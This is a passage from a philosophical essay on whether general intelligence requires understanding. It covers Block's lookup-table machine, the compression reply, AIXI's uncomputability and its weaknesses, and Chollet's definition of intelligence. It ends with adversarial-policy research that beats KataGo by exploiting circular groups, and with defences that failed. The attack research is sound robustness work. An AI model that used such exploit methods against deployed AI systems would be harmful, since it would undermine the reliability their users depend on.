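Block first complained that judges are too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaced the judge with a stricter standard, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly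 to any sequence of remarks.

He then imagined a machine that meets even this standard. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up. For a longer test, the programmers would write a longer list.

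Block's machine is a lookup table, which stores a ready-made output for every possible input, so it never has to work anything out. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of it and put it in.

Ned Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. Two systems could give the same responses to every possible input, yet only one of them might be intelligent. He compares the lookup-table machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones seems brilliant until we find out that he copies the first grandmaster's move against the second, then copies the second's answer against the first, and so on.

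Block would call Martians intelligent if they talked and wrote as well as we do, even if their minds turned out to work very differently from ours. He rules out only processing as simple as the table's. His verdict also doesn't depend on people having written the replies. He thinks the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

You can usually expose someone who has only memorised the answers by giving them an unfamiliar case, but Block's machine has a stored reply to anything a judge could say within an hour. The judge would have to look inside it or keep talking after the hour was up. Block points out that people cannot keep talking for ever either, because they die. This seems too quick, since death cuts short an ability that could otherwise have continued, while the machine runs out of entries. Block more or less accepts the difference,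 but says that to describe what a person could do with unlimited time and memory we have to talk about the mechanisms inside the person, and he was arguing that those mechanisms matter.

Some philosophers still think that how a system works inside doesn't affect whether it has beliefs. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, replaces a person's brain with a computer that runs a vast set of spreadsheets. Each row pairs a pattern of signals from the senses with a pattern of signals to the muscles, and gives the number of the spreadsheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as it did before. Pelczar argues that the spreadsheets would have the same beliefs as the brain they replaced, because he identifies having a belief with a way in which outputs depend on inputs. This position is consistent, and it would be attractive if we could know what a machine would do with every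 possible input, because we would then have little practical reason to look inside. But we see only a small sample of any real machine's behaviour and have to guess the rest, and how the machine works is some of the best evidence we can get.

### How big the table would be

Suppose that at each point in a conversation there are 20 sensible next words. There are then 400 ways to continue for two words and 8,000 for three. For 500 words, which take two or three minutes to say, there are 20⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁵⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is too few to store every 62-word conversation even if each atom could store one.

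The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, so that the table branches only when the other person speaks. If that person says half of the words, the number falls to 20²⁵⁰, or about 10³²⁵, which is still far too many to store. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, excluded most kinds of gibberish and still estimated that a judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different things in a single message of up to 500 characters.

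Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces the Chinese room with a "Summation Room", because conversation is hard to analyse when nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. People pass in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a man who can't add has to pass back the total. His first book is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. At the end of each path the man finds a total to copy out. The book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so each atom in the observable universe would have to hold 10¹²⁰ of them.

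Leaving out most of the entries would not help. If the book held 10²⁰ totals, the chance that it included a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

A second book does the same job in about a page. The man works column by column with a small table of single-digit sums, much as the clerk did, except that each column now has twenty digits. The running total in a column never goes above 199, so he has to keep track of at most three digits.

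| Task | Entries in a complete table |
|---|---|
| Adding two one-digit numbers | 100 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| Adding twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 500 words of conversation, with 20 choices for each word | about 10⁶⁵⁰ |
| An hour of typed conversation, by an estimate that Block discusses | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

When Levesque wrote, he thought a lookup table with 10²⁰ entries was the largest anyone could build. So a machine could perhaps add two ten-digit numbers by looking up the answer, but it couldn't add twenty ten-digit numbers that way.

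Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorising machine could last in a spoken conversation. He assumes that people say 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which is equivalent to 32 equally likely choices. This comes to about 16.7 bits a second, so in *t* seconds a person could say any of 2^(16.7*t*) things. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each of them and has *C* bits in all, the longest test it can pass is

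*t* = log₂(*C*) / 16.7

Shieber supposes that the machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. *C* is then about 5 × 10¹⁸³, and the machine lasts 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds, because *t* grows with the logarithm of *C*. Fetching an answer from the far side of a machine that large would take billions of years, even at the speed of light. When Shieber accounts for this delay, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

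### What is possible and what someone could build

Block knew the table would be impossibly large, but he was attacking a definition. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to reply sensibly to anything", then even an imaginary machine with that ability would be intelligent. An imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a definition, as long as it involves no contradiction. Block also suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the whole table might fit inside a head. Shieber's limit assumes that matter cannot be divided this way.

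I think Block's answer succeeds against the definition.

But a test can be reliable in practice even if it doesn't define what it tests for. A broken thermometer could in principle show the right temperature all year by luck, and nobody distrusts thermometers for that reason. Shieber argues similarly that passing the Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but that no machine in our universe could pass a test of reasonable length by memorising the replies. For anyone who wants to know what kinds of general intelligence engineers might build, this physical limit matters more than the logical possibility.

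### The compression reply

The compression reply to Block's example is that if a complete table will not fit in the world, a real machine with broad competence has to produce an enormous number of good answers from a much smaller store. It can do this only if the answers have some pattern and the machine uses it.

In Levesque's addition example, the man could sort each list before looking it up, because the order of the numbers doesn't change their total. The giant book would then need only one entry for all the orderings of a list, making it about 2 × 10¹⁸ times smaller. It would still be far too large, but it would already depend on a fact about addition. Another such fact is that the last digit of the total depends only on the last digits of the numbers. Someone who makes full use of that fact, column by column, ends up with the one-page method.

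In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate set of continuations for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program can store the name and use the same continuations for all of them. If there are 10,000 possible names, this makes that part of the table about 10,000 times smaller.

Most tables don't allow such savings, because there are far fewer short programs than long tables. Fewer than one in a million tables of a given length can be reproduced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the table. When a small program gives the right answers across a vast range of cases without being sent them, the task must have a great deal of structure and the program must exploit some of it.

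Dennett made an early version of this reply to Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed counting a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly *and* avoids an explosion in the resources it needs. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hájek later proposed that a machine taking the Turing test should also have to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. Block told Dennett that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted Block's main point, because the condition is about what happens inside the machine. Block was right. The compression reply removes the worry that a real machine might be a giant table, but it does not refute his conclusion about intelligence.

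Levesque also uses the reply against Searle. Whether a man who memorised the rule book would learn Chinese depends on what is in the book. Searle's argument needs a book that produces perfect Chinese conversation without teaching the man any Chinese. Levesque argues that there is no comparable book even for adding twenty numbers. Any book small enough to exist would have to break the numbers into parts and combine the results, and a man who learned to do that would have learned to add. Levesque sees no reason to expect Chinese to be easier to fake.

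McDermott goes further and questions whether Block's table would be unintelligent. If someone had written an intelligent program that talked like Aunt Bertha, a second program could convert it into a table by mechanically working out what it would say in every possible hour of conversation. Programmers do something similar on a small scale when they replace a loop that repeats an instruction three times with three copies of the instruction. McDermott sees no step in the conversion that would remove the intelligence, so he thinks nobody can assume the table has none.

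But many small changes can add up to a large one, and converting the program into a table removes the common source of its replies. The original program might store the name of Aunt Bertha's husband once, so that changing it there would change all her remarks about him. In the table the name appears in an astronomical number of entries, and correcting one leaves the others as they were. A common source is part of what distinguishes understanding from a collection of separate successes. It seems better to call the table a record of what an intelligent program would have said.

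### A compact program can still be shallow

The compression reply shows that a machine has to exploit structure, but exploiting structure is not the same as understanding it. The man with Levesque's one-page book exploits the structure of decimal numbers well. Levesque accepts that the man may not know that he is adding, or even that the marks are numbers, but says he still knows how to add. That is a fair use of "knows how", but the man has very little comprehension of his compact and perfectly reliable method. Like the clerk, he couldn't explain why he carries a digit, and he couldn't switch to base eight.

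A compact program may also consist of many heuristics, shortcuts that give the right answer in many cases and fail in others. Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program was a small collection of them. A machine with 10¹⁵ bits of storage, about 125 terabytes, could hold ten billion separate rules of about 2,000 words each, or roughly four rules for every second of an eighty-year life. That is far too few for a complete table of two-minute conversations, but it might be enough to handle most of the situations that people actually meet.

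This weakens Levesque's inference from addition to Chinese. Changing any digit in a list of numbers changes the total, and only one total is correct, so rough shortcuts don't work. Conversation leaves much more room for error, since "What makes you say that?" is a passable reply to thousands of remarks. Block observed that people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks. Conversation is therefore not necessarily harder to fake than addition just because there are far more possible conversations than sums.

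McDermott replies that nobody had produced a list of tricks that came close to working, and that people who imagine one are usually thinking of a chatbot that survived a few minutes with a lenient judge. A determined judge can also pose hard problems, such as a list of twenty ten-digit numbers to add up. The programmers could write a separate routine for addition, but they would also need routines for multiplication, for chess, for keeping track of who is related to whom, and for questions that combine several of these. Where topics combine freely, one general rule can replace a huge number of special ones. This creates pressure towards deeper rules, though it does not force a machine to find the deepest ones, and the pressure is weaker for a machine with plenty of storage.

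Block had a different doubt about compact programs. He imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. A longer conversation would not require a larger program, so the machine avoids the explosion in size that makes the lookup table infeasible. Block thought such a machine would be calculating the paths of particles and not thinking about your conversation, though he admitted he had not fully argued for this. The example does show that a program can use one kind of structure, here the laws of physics, to succeed at a task that seems to be about something else. But an accurate simulation would also reproduce the organisation of your brain, including whatever lets you explain things and correct your mistakes. On a functional account of understanding, that is a good reason to think the simulated person understands, even if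 the program running the simulation contains only physics.

Language models are much too small to be complete lookup tables. With 20 choices for each word, a text can continue for ten words in about 10¹³ ways, ten times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model. The size of a model does not show whether it has found general rules or a mass of shortcuts, so researchers have to examine trained networks to find out.

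The compression reply also relies only on a limit to how much a machine can store, and a program can use less storage by running for longer. A program that opens a four-digit combination lock by trying all 10,000 codes is a few lines long. It doesn't need a list of the codes that open particular locks or any information about how locks work.

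## AIXI, a general intelligence that works by blind search

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that takes the trade of running time for storage to its limit by trying every possible program. He wanted it to do well in any environment without advance knowledge of that environment. Nobody can build AIXI, but it is the clearest formal candidate for a system that is fully general and does nothing clever.

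### A score for general intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, its best strategy is to guess one head every time. A better agent would also count the heads and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

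The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* (pi) is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule that gives an action for every possible history. It doesn't matter how the agent works inside.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Coin tosses qualify, because a program can give the odds even though it can't predict the result.
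- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. It is low for a string with a simple pattern and high for a long random one.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
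- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

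Legg and Hutter admit that the simplest hypothesis is sometimes wrong. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" so far has won the note, but he will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A person too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. The score averages over many environments so that such luck counts for little.

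By this measure, Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is less intelligent than a very simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue gets almost no reward outside chess, and chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight.

### AIXI's cycle

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. In each turn it does the following:

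1. It takes the whole history of its actions, observations and rewards.
2. It goes through every possible program and keeps those that, given its past actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it received.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits.
4. It considers every plan, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible future observation. For each plan it runs all the remaining programs forward, adds up the rewards they would give, and takes the weighted average.
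5. It carries out the first action of the best plan, receives the next observation and reward, and starts again.

In symbols, as Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it, AIXI follows the plan *p* that maximises

Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*), summed over every program *q* that fits the history

Suppose AIXI has two buttons and has pressed the left one five times, receiving a reward of 1 each time. Suppose also that only two programs fit this history. (Real programs would be longer, and infinitely many would fit.) In a 3-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In a 10-bit program, the reward moves to the right button after five presses. The weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so the shorter program has 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of the longer one, or 128/129 of the total (about 99.2%). If AIXI looks only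 one press ahead, its expected reward is 0.992 from the left button and 0.008 from the right, so it presses left. If it then gets nothing, the 3-bit program no longer fits, the 10-bit program has all the weight, and AIXI switches to the right button.

The size of the rewards matters too. If the left button had been giving a reward of only 0.005, and the longer program still put a reward of 1 on the right, AIXI would press right, because 128 × 0.005 is 0.64, which is less than 1. The weights of long programs also add up, so 128 different 10-bit programs that all put the reward on the right would together weigh as much as the 3-bit program.

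AIXI has to compare whole plans because the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to less reward overall. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a large one. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting twice.

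The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed the predictive part of this method in the 1960s, and it predicts extremely well. If a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, a bound given by Hutter implies that Solomonoff's method will assign the correct next digit a probability below one half fewer than 1,400 times in the whole sequence.

There is no such guarantee for acting. Hutter considers a problem in which one answer out of *N* is right and the agent learns only whether each attempt was right or wrong, like trying codes on a combination lock. Every agent, including AIXI, will fail *N* − 1 times on some lock, because the right answer can be the last one it tries.

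### Why nobody can run it

AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no computer could carry out its procedure exactly, even with unlimited memory and time. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains why. AIXI must check what each program prints to find the ones that fit the history, but some programs never finish. No general method can tell which ones, a result that goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose a 40-bit program has been running for a year and has printed nothing. If it prints the right history tomorrow, it will outweigh a 50-bit rival 1,024 to 1. It may also never print anything, and no amount of waiting could confirm that. If we keep running more programs for longer, the chosen action will eventually settle on the correct one, but Hutter notes that we could never be sure it had.

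He therefore designed a version called AIXI*tl*, which a computer could run in principle. It uses only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per turn. These programs are complete agents rather than hypotheses about the world. Each one proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. A worthless program could win by printing a huge estimate, so Hutter admits only programs that come with a proof that their estimates are never too high. To find the proofs, AIXI*tl* generates every string of symbols up to a certain length and checks whether each is a valid proof. It then runs all the admitted programs each turn and takes the action with the highest estimate.

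Hutter calls the search for proofs "blind exhaustive search" and compares running all short programs to monkeys at typewriters. He proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well, judged by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. So if a program within those limits had such a proof and could do everything a human can, AIXI*tl* could too. AIXI*tl* would not use a good program that lacked such a proof.

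Each turn takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps, and searching for the proofs takes longer still. For *l* = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to get through them all, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Yet 100 bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text. For a program of 1,000 characters, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ candidates.

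Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one called MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors and samples possible futures instead of going through all of them. It has learned to play simple games such as noughts and crosses.

Hutter saw AIXI as reducing the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", but those questions contain most of the difficulty. To get rid of the factor 2^*l*, a system needs a way to identify candidates it can skip. Even natural selection, which is also blind, builds on partial successes, but AIXI*tl* does not. Present-day systems that generate and test candidates rely on a trained network to suggest promising ones. AIXI therefore shows that general competence needs no clever search if computing time is unlimited, but it is weak evidence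 that anyone could build a general intelligence this way.

### Does AIXI comprehend?

The argument that it does rests on the programs AIXI finds. A short program that reproduces a long history and keeps predicting correctly does much the same job as an explanation. If AIXI watched people add numbers, a program that adds would soon outweigh any program that merely stored the sums so far, for the same reason as in the compression reply to Block. AIXI would also cope with the change that the clerk with his 200-line table could not handle. If people switched to base eight, the adding program would need only a slightly longer version that used eight in place of ten, so AIXI would be using it after a few examples.

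The case against rests on how AIXI finds its programs. It follows the same procedure whatever the history is about, and it never has a reason to look at one program before another. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA. The cipher publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the message. A program that tries every possible divisor takes only a few lines, so AIXI gives it a high weight. For a typical key the program would have to try around 10³⁰⁸ divisors, but AIXI ignores running time. It would read the message without any insight into factoring. A mathematician who discovered a fast method would understand something about numbers that AIXI's short program leaves out.

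This example suggests that shortness alone is a poor sign of understanding. Legg and Hutter mention measures of complexity that also count running time, and remark that people would not usually call a short but extremely slow program simple. They mention these measures because they are computable, but counting running time would also help the compression account of understanding.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) contrasts picking out a single explanatory hypothesis with Solomonoff's method, which mixes many hypotheses to get the best prediction. AIXI never settles on one explanation. This matters less after a long history, when one short program, or a group of programs that agree, will often have nearly all the weight. A more serious problem is that AIXI may not know what would happen if it acted differently. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors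 and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI learns to predict correctly how well the actions it takes will turn out, but it generally doesn't learn this for the actions it doesn't take. This counts against it on the causal account of understanding.

Legg and Hutter don't think the question matters much. They reply to Searle that if understanding makes no measurable difference to what an agent achieves, it has no practical importance, and if it does make a difference, their score already measures it in part. In response to Block, they say they don't care whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large lookup table. Leike and Hutter later showed that if later rewards count for less and less, an agent that copies enough of AIXI's first moves from a table scores almost as highly as AIXI, whatever it does afterwards.

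This is a consistent position for people who want to measure results, but it means we cannot use the score to decide whether a general intelligence is dumb. It is more useful to distinguish AIXI's search from the programs it finds. The search comprehends nothing, but in a world with simple regularities, the programs with the most weight would amount to a world model, which AIXI would use to plan, correct its mistakes and deal with new cases. On a functional account, that is a good deal of understanding. So although nothing in its procedure is clever, AIXI is not a clear example of a dumb general intelligence.

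### Chollet's rival definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like on a known task by writing the solution into a program or by giving it unlimited training data. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience. Leaving out some refinements, each task contributes

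skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each task. "Difficulty of generalising" is a number between 0 and 1. It measures how much the shortest program that did perfectly in training would have to change to succeed in the test. Prior knowledge and experience count only the information that is relevant to the task.

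Suppose two systems each start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If one needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.9, they score 2.5 and 0.5. The first is five times as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled at it.

The definition penalizes some kinds of brute force but not others. A chess program with everything it needs built in scores close to zero because it has nothing left to learn. A program that succeeds through vast amounts of practice also scores low. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. However, the formula doesn't count computation, which Chollet lists among several things one could add. A system that looked at three examples, tried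 a trillion trillion programs and found one that worked on new cases could therefore score very highly.

Chollet argues that a program search that merely picks the simplest program consistent with past data can do well only when the future requires nothing new. For example, suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", this rule fails, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds.

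This is a fair warning about choosing a single simplest rule, but AIXI keeps every program that fits, including the longer ones, along with its whole history. It also starts with almost no knowledge of any particular task. On Chollet's formula as it stands, AIXI might therefore rank high on many tasks, even though he proposed the definition partly to exclude shortcuts. The formula is good at exposing memorisation but does not detect blind search. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

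Chollet also thinks aiming for "universal" intelligence is a mistake, because every measure requires choosing tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a very simple rule. Human intelligence is broad, but it suits the kinds of problems that humans have faced.

### Two defects

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid choosing tasks by including every computable environment and weighting each by the length of its program. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or technically, on the *reference machine* that runs it. This is fairly harmless for measuring complexity. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translating program, so switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. In 2003 Hutter thought AIXI depended only slightly on the choice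 of language, and he expected it to be "universally optimal". In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can ruin AIXI's performance.

They describe a language in which a very short program stands for a threatening world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but once the agent departs from it, all rewards are zero forever. Suppose the language gives this world 100 times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together. As long as AIXI obeys, the threatening world and the ordinary ones look identical, so it never gets evidence against the threat. If it disobeyed, it could expect at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, so it will keep obeying as long as the policy promises more than about 1% of the maximum.

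The policy can be very bad. If it predicts only every third digit correctly, AIXI will still follow it and be right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would do better. The bias looks small, because an ordinary program needs only about seven extra bits in this language. Leike and Hutter also show that an AIXI with a bad language can come close to the lowest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, and that with another language an agent that does nothing comes close to the highest. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice of language that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also acknowledges that AIXI may never act optimally if its starting weights are bad.

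Nobody would pick such a language by accident, so this is not a prediction about real machines. But researchers haven't found a language natural enough to settle which one to use. Exploring more would help AIXI escape false threats, but it would then have to try actions it had good reason to think were disastrous. The result weakens the claim that AIXI assumes nothing about the world, because AIXI needs sensible starting weights, and whoever chooses the language supplies them.

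The other defect is that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two separate machines. Each has a work tape that the other cannot reach, and they exchange only actions, observations and rewards. A real computer sits inside its environment, which can alter or destroy it. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of it.

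A common illustration is a robot that runs AIXI and has an anvil. It could learn that other machines stop working when an anvil lands on them. But its hypotheses describe only what comes in from outside, and none of them includes the fact that its own choices come from a computer in the robot's head, so it might drop the anvil on itself to see what happens. Leike and Hutter point out that a program that stops producing observations can be interpreted as a world in which the agent dies, so AIXI can give death some probability. It still cannot learn about its own death from experience, because its observations have always continued so far.

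Hutter raised a more ordinary version of the problem in 2003. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it has learned that it should recharge. He concluded that such a robot would need some built-in abilities to keep itself going, as animals have reflexes.

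## Go programs and orbit predictors outside their usual conditions

Hutter's robot works perfectly until its battery runs low, then fails because nothing it has learned covers that case. Real systems have similar gaps. One is a superhuman program for the board game Go, and another predicts planetary orbits almost without error. Researchers tested both in conditions their training had hardly covered.

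### How groups live and die in Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties, and most rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. A surrounded group without two eyes usually dies. It can still escape by capturing some of the stones around it first, so players count liberties to see which side will run out sooner.

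A group lives or dies by the same rule whatever its shape, whether it forms a closed ring or a line.

### The circular attack on KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned from millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to search ahead. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits make the program stronger.

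Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own side of the games, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary first found a way to get KataGo, playing without look-ahead, to pass while behind on points. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that blocked this trick and trained the adversary again, and it then found a more serious weakness.

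In the new attack, the adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but takes none of them. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

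| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

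The adversary otherwise plays poorly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's game records, *Human games*.

Another of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on a popular Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a top professional to beat practically anyone. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that he received two extra stones and more time to make the match roughly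 even.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

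Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had run for much longer and included more kinds of circular position. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a different network design. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones, so the new program used a vision transformer, in which each layer can relate any part of the board to any other.

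| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Circular positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two defences largely stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained against but failed against new ones. The vision transformer had not trained against any attack, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary. The new attackers mostly varied the size of the ring, its location, or the stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and have no more trouble defending against one version than another.

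The researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, even though the network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because KataGo trains only against an opponent that plays the way it does, and some kinds of position seldom come up. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a hybrid of the two designs was better at recognising circular patterns, but Tseng and colleagues describe it as still vulnerable.

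All of these tests predate August 2026, when KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks. KataGo's training site describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient but does not mention circular groups. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against the attack. The 2024 result gives some reason to expect that the weakness is still there, though the transformer in that test was probably smaller and weaker than the current ones.

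### How much KataGo understands about capture

KataGo's failures in rare positions don't show that it has no concept of a living group. In ordinary positions it judges life and death better than any professional. The adversary's win rate also fell from 100% to 72% as KataGo searched further ahead.

However, the rule for capture is simple and applies equally to rings. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The network's internal activity was fairly similar through the 25th layer, but a few channels diverged sharply in the 26th. The ring itself therefore seems to affect KataGo's judgement.

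Someone who counts fence posts by walking along the fence until it ends will get the right number unless the fence forms a closed loop. Nobody has shown that KataGo does anything this specific, but its method could likewise give the right answer for almost every group that comes up in normal play without being the rule itself.

The failed attempts to fix KataGo are better evidence of its limited understanding than its original losses. A player who saw why they had misjudged a ring could handle rings of other sizes. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to slight variations, much as Skemp's boy would have needed another rule for each new kind of sum. I think KataGo understands capture to some degree, but much less than its results suggest.

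### A network that predicts orbits

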